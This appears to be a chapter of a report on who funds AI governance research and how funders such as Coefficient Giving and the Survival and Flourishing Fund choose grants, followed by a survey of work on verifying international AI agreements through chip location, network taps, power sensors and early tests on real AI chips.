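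The European Research Council has long offered established researchers in any discipline up to €2.5 million over five years. A lawyer can apply with a project on AI, but has to compete with historians and economists. In 2024, Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its AI safety institute. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, distributes part of that money to academics, mainly for research on technical safety.

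The directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awards about $247 million a year. That is nearly two-thirds of federal grants in these fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. In January 2026 Congress told the NSF not to cut the directorate by more than 5%. On 3 April the NSF's leaders announced they would close it during the 2027 fiscal year. Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'* takes this account from a lawsuit that scientific societies and researchers filed on 9 November 2026 to stop the closure.

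Researchers felt the effects well before the fiscal year began in October. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) reports that on 17 August the NSF published 12 calls for basic research, covering most of its directorates but not social science. The social science directorate had also not replaced departing programme officers, the staff who manage grants, according to The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026). Political scientists studying AI treaties had lost the obvious place to apply, although computer scientists working on AI safety could still look for an NSF call.

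The closure may not be final. According to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), by FABBS, an association of behavioural scientists that is one of the groups suing, the White House wants to cut the whole NSF's budget from about $8.75 billion to $4 billion, but Congress largely rejected similar cuts the year before. The House committee's spending bill doesn't mention the closure, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*.

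The lawsuit lists research on the use and effects of AI among the work at risk. AI governance was probably a small part of the $247 million, which also pays for psychology and economics. The larger loss may be in training, because these grants support the departments that train researchers to study treaties or regulators.

Some research subjects have also become politically risky. In May 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had sent him a list of misinformation research grants to terminate. FedScoop published the message in *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*. The White House denied that the message contradicted earlier testimony by the president's science adviser, who had said the White House did not choose which proposals the National Science Foundation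 funds. An American academic who studies AI-generated propaganda would have reason to look for private money.

### Why work at a university, and why not?

Tenure is a university's main advantage over a think tank. A tenured professor can spend ten years on verification even if funders lose interest after two, and can criticise a donor without risking their salary. But most people in these groups don't have tenure, and the postdocs and students who do much of the research need the next grant as much as think-tank employees do.

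Universities also put different disciplines close together, so a lawyer drafting an inspection clause can easily ask a computer scientist whether inspectors could carry it out. Students provide a steady supply of future staff, which a think tank has to build through fellowships. A university's name may also help abroad, because a Chinese scholar can probably explain a visit to Oxford more easily than one to a Washington institute that advises Congress.

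Academic career incentives, however, discourage this work, because departments mainly promote people for articles in their own discipline's leading journals. A memo that changes a regulation may count for little. Britain is a partial exception, since its 2021 national research assessment gave a quarter of the marks to effects outside academia. Even so, a young political scientist who spends a year learning how AI chips work may have fewer publications than rivals who didn't.

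Most academics also have only the same access to frontier AI as ordinary customers. They can prompt a model but not inspect its weights or training data, so they can't check much of what its developer claims about it.

University researchers need compute to run their own experiments. UKRI's call guaranteed its new lab 2 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 230 chips continuously. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would take 21.6 million chip-hours, almost 11 times the lab's yearly allowance. Academics can study small models with the lab's allowance, but they cannot reproduce what the largest developers do.

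### Nvidia's gift of compute

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, the American chip maker, pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* puts the yearly value at $50 million. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would buy 20 million chip-hours a year, ten times the allowance of a new British lab.

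The gift will help researchers who run experiments. Nvidia says BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London will receive a share, and promises most of it to the wider British AI safety and security community. It doesn't say in its announcement how other researchers can apply. The law lecturer gets nothing, because chip-hours can't pay for an assistant or time away from teaching. A small lab may also struggle to use its share unless somebody else pays for engineers.

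The gift's headline value is uncertain because Nvidia set it before agreeing on suppliers and commercial terms. Nvidia will pay for access through British cloud companies in its partner programme, so the gift also brings business to firms that rent out Nvidia chips. Some of the research will use Nvidia's security software. The gift could still remove a serious obstacle for technical researchers.

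### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, despite a £13.3 million award from Open Philanthropy in 2018. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005 and tried to protect its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. But the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

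The institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds". In a final report quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, described a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty. In an extract published in Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, he also warned that the report would not be unbiased. Oxford thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the decision in its statement, which appears in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. The detailed public account therefore comes almost entirely from the institute's side.

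Sandberg accepted in his report that the institute might have survived if it had worked harder on university politics and faculty relations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. A group inside a university needs its host's consent to hire people and accept grants, however much a donor is willing to give. GovAI had already left Oxford and could make these decisions with its own board. Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund work at Oxford, and eleven months after the closure it recommended the £4.25 million grant to the AI Governance Initiative, which has a different host, the Oxford Martin School.

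## Who funds the field, and how do they choose what to fund?

Private money for AI governance comes from two groups of donors with different concerns. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Longview Philanthropy mainly want to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. The European AI & Society Fund and an American coalition called Humanity AI focus more on how AI affects people's rights, work and say in public life. Governments fund their own AI institutes, and Britain's reportedly has far more money than America's.

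### How much the main funders give

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, has recent totals for the first set of donors. Its author calls many of the numbers best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million, 226 grants | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
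| SFF | $35 million, 89 grants | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, 27 grants | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million, 234 grants | $6 million | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | 2 |

The forecasts for 2026 are especially rough. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on what to support. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the digest's forecast for the whole year is double that increase. This would be far too high if the rise came largely from a few unusually large gifts in the spring. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The forecast for 2026 assumes that it will spend as much on AI that year as it reportedly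 gave to all causes in 2025.

All these totals combine governance with technical safety research. Coefficient's individual grants give a minimum for its governance funding. Good Ventures' 2025 grants to IAPS and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative come to about $17 million, spread over two and four years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes nearly every recommendation with its amount, so its support for AI governance can be added up. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29 million of that to AI. Twenty recipients, including GovAI, IAPS and the Oxford initiative, mainly do policy, legal or standards work on AI. Together they account for about $8.2 million, or 28% of the AI money. Adding four groups that mostly campaign or poll the public raises the total to $11.6 million.

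Someone else could reasonably make different choices about what to count. This count leaves out $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and includes $1.0 million for a forerunner of RAND's AI centre. The RAND entry also shows that Jaan Tallinn, the investor behind SFF, has supported RAND's work on AI, which RAND's own donor list doesn't make clear.

### What each funder means by AI governance

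Coefficient counts a study as AI governance if it could help reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. That definition includes technical work such as testing models and protecting their weights from theft. A grant for better tests of dangerous abilities could be counted as either governance or technical safety, which is one reason total governance funding is hard to calculate precisely.

The restriction applied to Coefficient Giving's governance call, not to everything it funds. In June 2026 Coefficient offered $10–30 million for work on AI and global health, including policy development, with particular attention to poorer countries. It didn't want proposals for new AI tools.

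Tallinn's priorities are more restrictive towards AI itself. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, he favours certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees, off-switches and controls built into hardware. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also runs two smaller panels with different aims. It says the Freedom panel looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, while the Fairness panel wants AI to empower people who have little power. In 2025 the Fairness panel recommended $170,000 for a responsible AI lab at Cornell University that no other panel supported.

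SFF can recommend grants to charities anywhere except in countries "considered adversarial to the US". It doesn't name those countries, but the rule presumably excludes Concordia AI in Beijing. It considers individuals only if a charity agrees to receive the money for them.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds academic science. Its AI safety agenda excludes research aimed at advocating a specific law, so think tanks are unlikely to get much funding from it. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, is interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between AI systems.

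*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* leaves out two other donors. One is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It made four grants, worth $1.5 million in total, in SFF's grant round in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). About half the money went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and most of the rest to The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. These grants suggest what kinds of governance work the institute likes to fund, but they are too old to indicate its current budget.

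The second omission is Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to commit part of their future earnings to charity. Coefficient Giving suggests it as a possible funder for projects too small for Coefficient Giving's own governance call. Founders Pledge also receives money on behalf of other organisations, so grants that pass through it don't necessarily come from its own donors. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with Founders Pledge as the receiving charity.

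The European AI & Society Fund pools money from 14 foundations and was supporting 30 organisations in 2023. It wants independent groups to be able to defend people's rights and interests when governments and companies adopt AI. A study of software in welfare offices is close to the centre of the fund's interests, though Coefficient would probably have rejected it under its governance call.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) explains why more foundations don't fund this field. Its researchers interviewed 11 European foundations. Few mentioned AI in their programmes, and most described their subject as democracy. A foundation usually started funding technology because one trustee or programme manager pushed for it. At one foundation, a trustee had paid for two conferences on AI, but colleagues found the field "too complicated" to go further.

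Humanity AI is much larger. Cummings (2026), writing for a grant-search company, reports that this coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, has promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. So far it has announced grants worth only a small part of the total. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* mentions $500,000 for TechEquity, which presses technology companies to spread prosperity more widely, and $3 million for AI Civics, a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities use AI.

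The grants Cummings describes add up to $7.5 million (nine grants of $500,000 plus AI Civics), which leaves more than $10 million of the announced $18 million unexplained. The coalition also planned a $10 million open call for the summer of 2026. If the total included that call, most of the difference would be explained, but much of the $18 million would have had no recipient yet.

### How Coefficient ran its governance call

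When it opened the call in 2024, Coefficient asked for proposals in six areas:

| Area | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Rules on compute, tests of models, security for model weights |
| Policy development | Government proposals detailed enough to debate and carry out |
| Frontier company policy | Incident reporting, outside audits, red lines for developers |
| International AI governance | Routes to agreements and cooperation between states |
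| Law | Liability, antitrust, drafting of statutes |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | Forecasts of AI progress and of how it could cause harm |

The British law lecturer who wants to study inspectors' powers could have applied under law or international governance. The first step was an expression of interest, on which Coefficient suggested spending no more than an hour. Its staff looked mainly at whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, and how well the applicant made decisions under uncertainty. They aimed to answer within three weeks but rarely gave reasons.

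If the answer was yes, the lecturer would spend another two to six hours on a full proposal. In it, the lecturer had to state which questions the study would answer, for whom, and which related questions it would not address. Coefficient again aimed to reply within three weeks. One member of staff then investigated the grant, discussed changes with the lecturer and settled the budget. At this stage Coefficient also considered whether the cost was reasonable and whether the lecturer had thought about how the project could do harm.

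Finally, after lawyers had checked the grant, Good Ventures or another donor could pay it. Coefficient was in touch with more than 20 other philanthropists in 2024 and told applicants that letting it share their proposals would make funding "substantially more likely". Those donors declined most of its recommendations, but together they still probably gave more than $50 million in the area that year.

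A first grant from Coefficient was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. The lower end would pay for about one think-tank researcher. If a lecturer needed only $80,000 for an assistant and some travel, Coefficient preferred that a smaller funder pay, but it would consider the project if others had turned it down. It also discouraged people from setting up new organisations with several broad aims.

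This process is quick for applicants and lets an investigator improve a promising but badly planned project, but it depends heavily on a few busy people. Coefficient intended to fund every proposal that was good enough, with no limit on the number of grants. By October 2024 it had more applications than its staff could investigate. It kept the call open but raised the standard, so it rejected some proposals it would earlier have taken to the next stage.

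Coefficient's call closed on 25 January 2026. In a notice that Granted AI reproduces, Coefficient explained that it expected to give more to AI governance in 2026 but wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves. It will probably open other governance calls but has set no date. Meanwhile, people its staff already know have a better chance of funding than unknown people with equally good ideas.

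Coefficient still takes applications for some related work. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes Coefficient's programme for training, events and public communication about advanced AI, which makes grants averaging around $300,000 and decides most applications within three months. The lecturer could use a grant to start a summer school on treaty law, but probably not to write the study.

### How the S-process divides money

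The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses grants with the "S-process", which Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and Tallinn developed. The "S" stands for simulation, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. SFF asks each panel member, called a recommender, how useful the next dollar would be to each applicant, rather than asking the panel to vote on each application.

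That value normally falls as an applicant gets more money. The first $100,000 might pay for a researcher with an excellent project, while the third might pay for a nicer office. Each recommender enters a declining curve for every applicant they have assessed. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it assigns some money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, given what the applicant already has.

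Suppose Ana and Ben have $400,000 to divide among a verification lab, a law institute and an organiser of Track 2 talks. The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell lists the values of an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| | Verification lab | Law institute | Dialogue organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 1, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 3 | 10, 8, 2 |
| Average of the two | 5.5, 4, 1 | 7, 5, 3 | 5, 4, 1 |

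Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab because she values its first $100,000 at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the dialogue organiser for the same reason. On her second turn, Ana values another $100,000 for the lab at 8 and the first $100,000 for the law institute at 7, so she gives to the lab again. Ben likewise gives to the organiser again.

The lab and the organiser each get $200,000, and the law institute gets nothing, even though it is the only applicant that both recommenders like. If the budget were $600,000, the extra $200,000 would all go to the institute, because Ana would value its first $100,000 at 7 and the lab's third at 2, and Ben would then value the institute's second $100,000 at 5.

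Using the average values gives a different result. The four highest averages are 7 and 5 for the law institute, 5.5 for the lab and 5 for the organiser, so the institute receives $200,000 and the lab and the organiser receive $100,000 each.

SFF prefers the first method because it wants to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This protects unusual ideas that a committee would weaken or reject. It can also lead SFF to fund a project that everyone except its champion considers useless, which is how Ana sees the dialogue organiser. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they object to, although none did in the second half of 2023.

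Tallinn also states how much he values letting each recommender allocate each additional dollar. If he trusted Ana more than Ben and gave her three of the four turns, she would spend her third turn on the law institute. The lab would then get $200,000 and the other two grantees $100,000 each. Recommenders discuss their numbers and revise them over several meetings, and Tallinn can change the final amounts the algorithm produces.

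In 2025 SFF added an artificial recommender whose curves were the average of the other recommenders' curves, which helps applicants like the law institute. GovAI seems to have benefited too. The six members of the main panel recommended nothing for it, but the artificial recommender contributed $431,000 of its $756,000. The main panel may still have thought well of GovAI, since recommenders have no reason to add money if they expect others to cover what an applicant needs.

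Planned budgets also did little to constrain SFF's 2025 results. SFF had expected to give $10–20 million in total and $2–4 million through the Freedom panel, but that panel's three members together recommended $14.0 million, almost as much as the six on the main panel. One enthusiastic recommender can help an applicant more than convincing the whole group.

An applicant first has to obtain a "speculation grant", an early payment that a trusted individual can approve before the panels meet. SFF notes that over 95% of the applications its panels evaluated had one, which means that applicants without one seldom reach a panel. The figure does not measure how many applications succeed.

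The full round takes six to eight months. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce the results in September. According to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, SFF set aside $14–28 million for that round and another $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so its 2026 total will overstate what it gives to AI. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same procedure but plans four rounds a year, with two months between the first deadline and the results.

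### Regranting

A regrantor gives away money that a donor or platform has set aside. The regrantor finds a project and decides alone how much it should get, and the platform pays. On Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, this can take just days, and anyone can see the applications and decisions.

Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, enough to pay a think-tank researcher for roughly seven weeks, while Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million. Small, quick grants suit a first study by someone without a track record, or a trip to a meeting next month. For the law lecturer, the best option in 2026 is probably a regrantor who knows arms-control law. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, is another option, but *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that the fund is in transition and may pay late.

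Regranting risks favouritism because a regrantor mostly hears about projects through friends and colleagues and can fund them without anyone else's agreement. Publishing every grant makes poor choices visible but doesn't bring in applicants the regrantor has never met.

SFF's speculation grants work in a similar way. Of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025, $6.2 million had already reached the recipients as these early grants. For the Secure AI Project, one of the policy groups, individuals approved $520,000 before the panels settled on $383,000, and the project kept the larger sum.

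The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also made grants that nobody applied for. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes a committee, set up in 2024, that chooses recipients on its own initiative.

### What governments spend

Government institutes are large compared with most think tanks. A September 2026 opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint put the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget at about £66 million and that of CAISI, its American counterpart, at $10 million. At $1.32 to the pound, the British institute has almost nine times as much. LawAI gives a similar figure for CAISI, but neither source is an official budget, and both may be based on the same press reports.

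The column also mentions £240 million that the British government gave the institute in 2025. This is 3.6 times the annual budget of £66 million, so it is most likely a multi-year award that includes that budget, and adding the two would count some of the money twice. Canada's institute gets less, an average of C$10 million a year.

Coefficient's estimated $400 million for AI safety in 2025 is about four times the combined annual budgets of the British and American institutes. But the institutes have access that Coefficient can't buy, because developers let them test some models before release and officials already work with them.

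Outside researchers can't count on much of this money. An institute has to pay its own staff and buy computing power first, and Mint's figures don't show how much is left for grants. The clearest exception is Canada, which gives grants to academics through CIFAR.

The EU's AI Office enforces rules, so outside researchers usually look to the European Commission's grant programmes for funding. In 2023, one call for work on citizens' rights offered €16 million across five priorities, including rights in the digital age. Grants started at €75,000. Some of the groups that the European AI & Society Fund supports chose not to apply because the paperwork was too heavy.

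Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has traditionally favoured universities and research institutes. In 2023 the Commission planned a call for proposals on the "human-friendly deployment" of AI. In the call's description, it encouraged many kinds of organisation to apply but did not mention civil society groups, even though several work on the rights and biases the call covered.

### How grant terms affect the research

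In early 2023 the European AI & Society Fund asked the groups it supports what they needed most. Their main answer was multi-year funding for their core costs. Groups that depended on project grants found it hard to keep operating, and some could offer staff only short and "borderline precarious" contracts. Many expected to shrink or stop their work on AI if nobody replaced the fund's grant.

The survey was voluntary, and the respondents had an interest in asking for fewer restrictions. Their complaint is still plausible, because hiring takes time. If a think tank needs six months to recruit a researcher, a one-year grant pays for six months of work and a two-year grant for 18. The researcher will also start looking for another job well before the money runs out, and may leave just after learning enough about AI chips to be useful on verification.

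Project grants also make it harder to respond to events. Coefficient's first two stages alone could take six weeks, before an investigation began. A think tank could help in a debate as short as the Senate's on state AI laws only if it already had staff who weren't committed to another study.

General support solves that problem, but it isn't always predictable. Almost all of SFF's grants are for general support, yet recipients have to apply again for each round, and the recommenders change. SFF recommended $5,000 for GovAI in the second half of 2023 and 150 times as much in 2025. A director can't offer anyone a permanent job based on funding that varies this much.

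Conditions can make even a large award uncertain. In 2025, $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000 award was a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if GovAI raises money from other donors. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the algorithm. SFF sensibly hopes the pledges will broaden recipients' support, but recipients have to spend more time fundraising.

Funders have good reasons to restrict some grants. A new organisation can show that one project is worth funding long before anyone can judge the organisation as a whole, and a one-year grant limits the loss if the project fails. Coefficient usually started with a small grant and renewed it once there was evidence of success. The four-year award to the Oxford initiative suggests that Coefficient will make longer commitments to groups it trusts.

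Coefficient set a higher standard for general support than for projects and expected the recipient's plans to stay close to what it had already done well. A think tank with a good record on company safety policies could get unrestricted money to continue that work. If it wanted to move into verification, Coefficient advised it to apply for a project grant. As a result, the researchers entering a neglected subject would have the shortest contracts.

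## Who works on verifying AI agreements, and what is still undone?

Verification of AI agreements is one of these neglected subjects, with perhaps the equivalent of 20 to 45 people working on it full-time worldwide. Most of their output so far is designs on paper. In 2026 a few groups began testing devices on real AI chips, but only in small numbers.

### What an inspector has to establish

Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model unless it passes agreed safety tests. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 10,000 chips would reach that limit in about 29 days.

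An inspector would need to know where the chips are, what they computed, and whether either country has other chips that it didn't report. The inspector would also need to confirm that the test results are genuine and belong to the right model. Baker and colleagues add that somebody still has to show the rule itself makes people safer, which no inspection can do.

A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal. To make the chip seem closer, a cheat would have to steal the secret key with which it signs its replies and use that key in another device near the server. Longview Philanthropy's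 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a 2025 call for research on features that report or limit how chips are used, mentions an early prototype and asks for tests against this kind of attack.

It is much harder to find out what the chips computed. An inspector can easily see that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The owner also has good reasons to keep the model and the customers' data secret.

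Hidden chips are a different problem, because nobody can attach a monitoring device to a data centre they don't know about. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to look for them with satellite images, infrared sensing and records of chip sales. The agencies would have to find small sites too if developers could train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues deliberately assume they will. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether somebody could break an agreement by using consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

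### The main designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three rely on technology and three on people.

| Layer | How it could expose a forbidden training run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the reported work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
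| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Analysts probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the run | Few people may know about it, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors notice inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants or intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

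A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and the others would make up for its mistakes. If three layers each missed half of all violations independently, together they would miss one in eight. In practice some failures would be related. For example, a government that can frighten data centre staff weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues concentrates on secrecy. A country has to reveal something about its computing to show that it is complying, and it may believe that this makes it less secure. The report's scheme therefore leaves the sensitive analysis to a jointly checked data centre. The devices in each country's own data centres have only one job, which should make them easier to inspect than general-purpose AI chips.

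The newest design study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is a joint work by Chinese and Western researchers. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these rely respectively on inspections by people, mathematical proof, and equipment in data centres.

Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Shih and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the three approaches complement each other but are not equally mature. They call for more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

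### How one design would work

A scheme with network taps, power meters and a trusted cluster, which is a small group of computers that both countries have checked, could work as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the taps and install them on the cables that connect the AI chips.
2. While the chips work, each tap turns the passing data into a fingerprint, a short code that would change if the data changed but doesn't reveal them.
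3. The operator reports which programs the data centre ran, with which models and data, and for how long.
4. The inspector picks moments at random. The operator sends the full details of those moments to the trusted cluster, which repeats the calculations and compares the results with the fingerprints.
5. The trusted cluster adds up the computing in all the reported jobs and compares the total with an estimate from the power meters.
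6. The inspector learns whether everything matched and whether any training run passed 10²⁵ operations without the agreed tests, but never sees the model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents a schematic design for a device that could do the second step. IFP lists random re-computation among the most relevant technologies.

AI chips can produce slightly different numbers when they run the same model twice, because small rounding differences build up. This makes it hard to check a calculation by repeating it. If the inspector requires an exact match, honest operators will fail, but a generous tolerance could let cheating go undetected. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

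The meters also have to be accurate, especially in large data centres, where a small percentage error could conceal a forbidden run. Suppose they can measure total computing to within 5%. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 500 chips, which would take about 19 months to reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations. In one with 100,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,000, which would reach the limit in 58 days.

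### How soon could any of this be ready?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also mentions a more demanding audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed it don't think it is feasible yet.

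| Task | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Periodic visits to data centres | Possible now (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up, but of uncertain effect (Baker and colleagues) |
| Mechanisms that fit existing AI chips | One to five years from 2025, as a target (Longview Philanthropy) |
| Verifying rules on computing in data centres | Not possible today, possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
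| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | Not possible today, perhaps possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited today, limited after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

These are expert judgements and have no track record as forecasts. The Oxford report elsewhere estimates "within a few years" for data centres, so the work may take less than five years. But the five years begin only when the serious effort does. If that effort started at the end of 2026 and took the full five years, verification would be ready in late 2031, two years after Plan A's deadline for a pause in training.

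### The first tests on real chips

Sensors have the best public test results so far. An AI chip draws current in a different pattern when training a model than when running one to answer questions. A sensor clamped around the supply cable can detect the difference without access to the chip's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) each trained software to recognise those differences from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip itself rather than an outside sensor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that both programs classified about 97–98% of cases correctly. Against some disguises that were absent from the training examples, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other, where a second test raised it back to at least 98%.

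Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, reversed the method. He taught the software to recognize permitted work rather than forbidden work, using only recordings of a chip answering questions or sitting idle. The software then flagged anything that looked different. A cheat would have to make training resemble the specific work the operator had reported, which is harder than making it look unlike ordinary training.

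He ran the test on one Nvidia H200 chip. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that he hid among permitted work, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips each had one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. The rate is unreliable, though, because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that didn't occur on many chips at once, but somebody would have to test that on a large cluster, with much bigger models than the small one Kimpson used.

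An operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. Kimpson set his alarm threshold so that 5% of the permitted recordings would exceed it. When he mixed 18 stretches of training with 340 of permitted work, training made up just over 5% of the total. Since training scored highest, the threshold rose into the range of the training scores, and the software no longer caught one form of hidden training. Neither the software nor a check with ordinary, undisguised training revealed the fault. Inspectors need a way to be sure what the chip is doing while they make the recording, and better sensors won't solve that problem.

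Kimpson fixed the disguises in advance and didn't test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise until it works, as a state would.

### Who does the work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has produced the broadest study. Its 27 authors list 24 institutes and departments as affiliations, including two with long experience of arms control, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. None of the 24 makes chips or servers. RAND's work is closer to engineering. It employs three of the five people who wrote the six-layer study, including Gabriel Kulp, who also co-wrote one of the sensor studies.

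The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop development of superhuman AI until someone can make it safe, has a small technical governance team. Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford report and wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Lisa Thiergart. Kimpson's experiment tests an idea from their work.

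The Safe AI Forum, which also organises unofficial dialogues between scientists, published the US-China study. Its authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong on the Chinese side, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Christoph Winter of LawAI on the Western side. A shared text gives officials in both countries a starting point but does not bind either government.

A few companies build and test verification equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that uses network taps and re-computation on a rack of H200 chips. It also hosted the chip that Kimpson used. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, and a government pays a separate team to try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures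 and its successes. Amodo's account of both projects comes from the people building them, so the published results will be more informative.

### How many people is that?

IFP says that "barely 50" people worldwide work on technical verification by "some optimistic measures", but doesn't explain those measures. A rough count from published work gives a similar number.

Eight of the main studies (the Oxford, RAND and US-China reports, the three sensor studies, Scher and Thiergart's survey and Shavit's 2023 paper) have 49 different authors between them. Most of the 49 have other work, and the Oxford report credits everyone who contributed ideas or writing. If they spend a quarter to half of their time on verification, they are the equivalent of 12 to 25 full-time researchers. Allowing for another 10 to 20 engineers at Amodo, Lucid and similar firms, who publish less, the total is about 20 to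 45.

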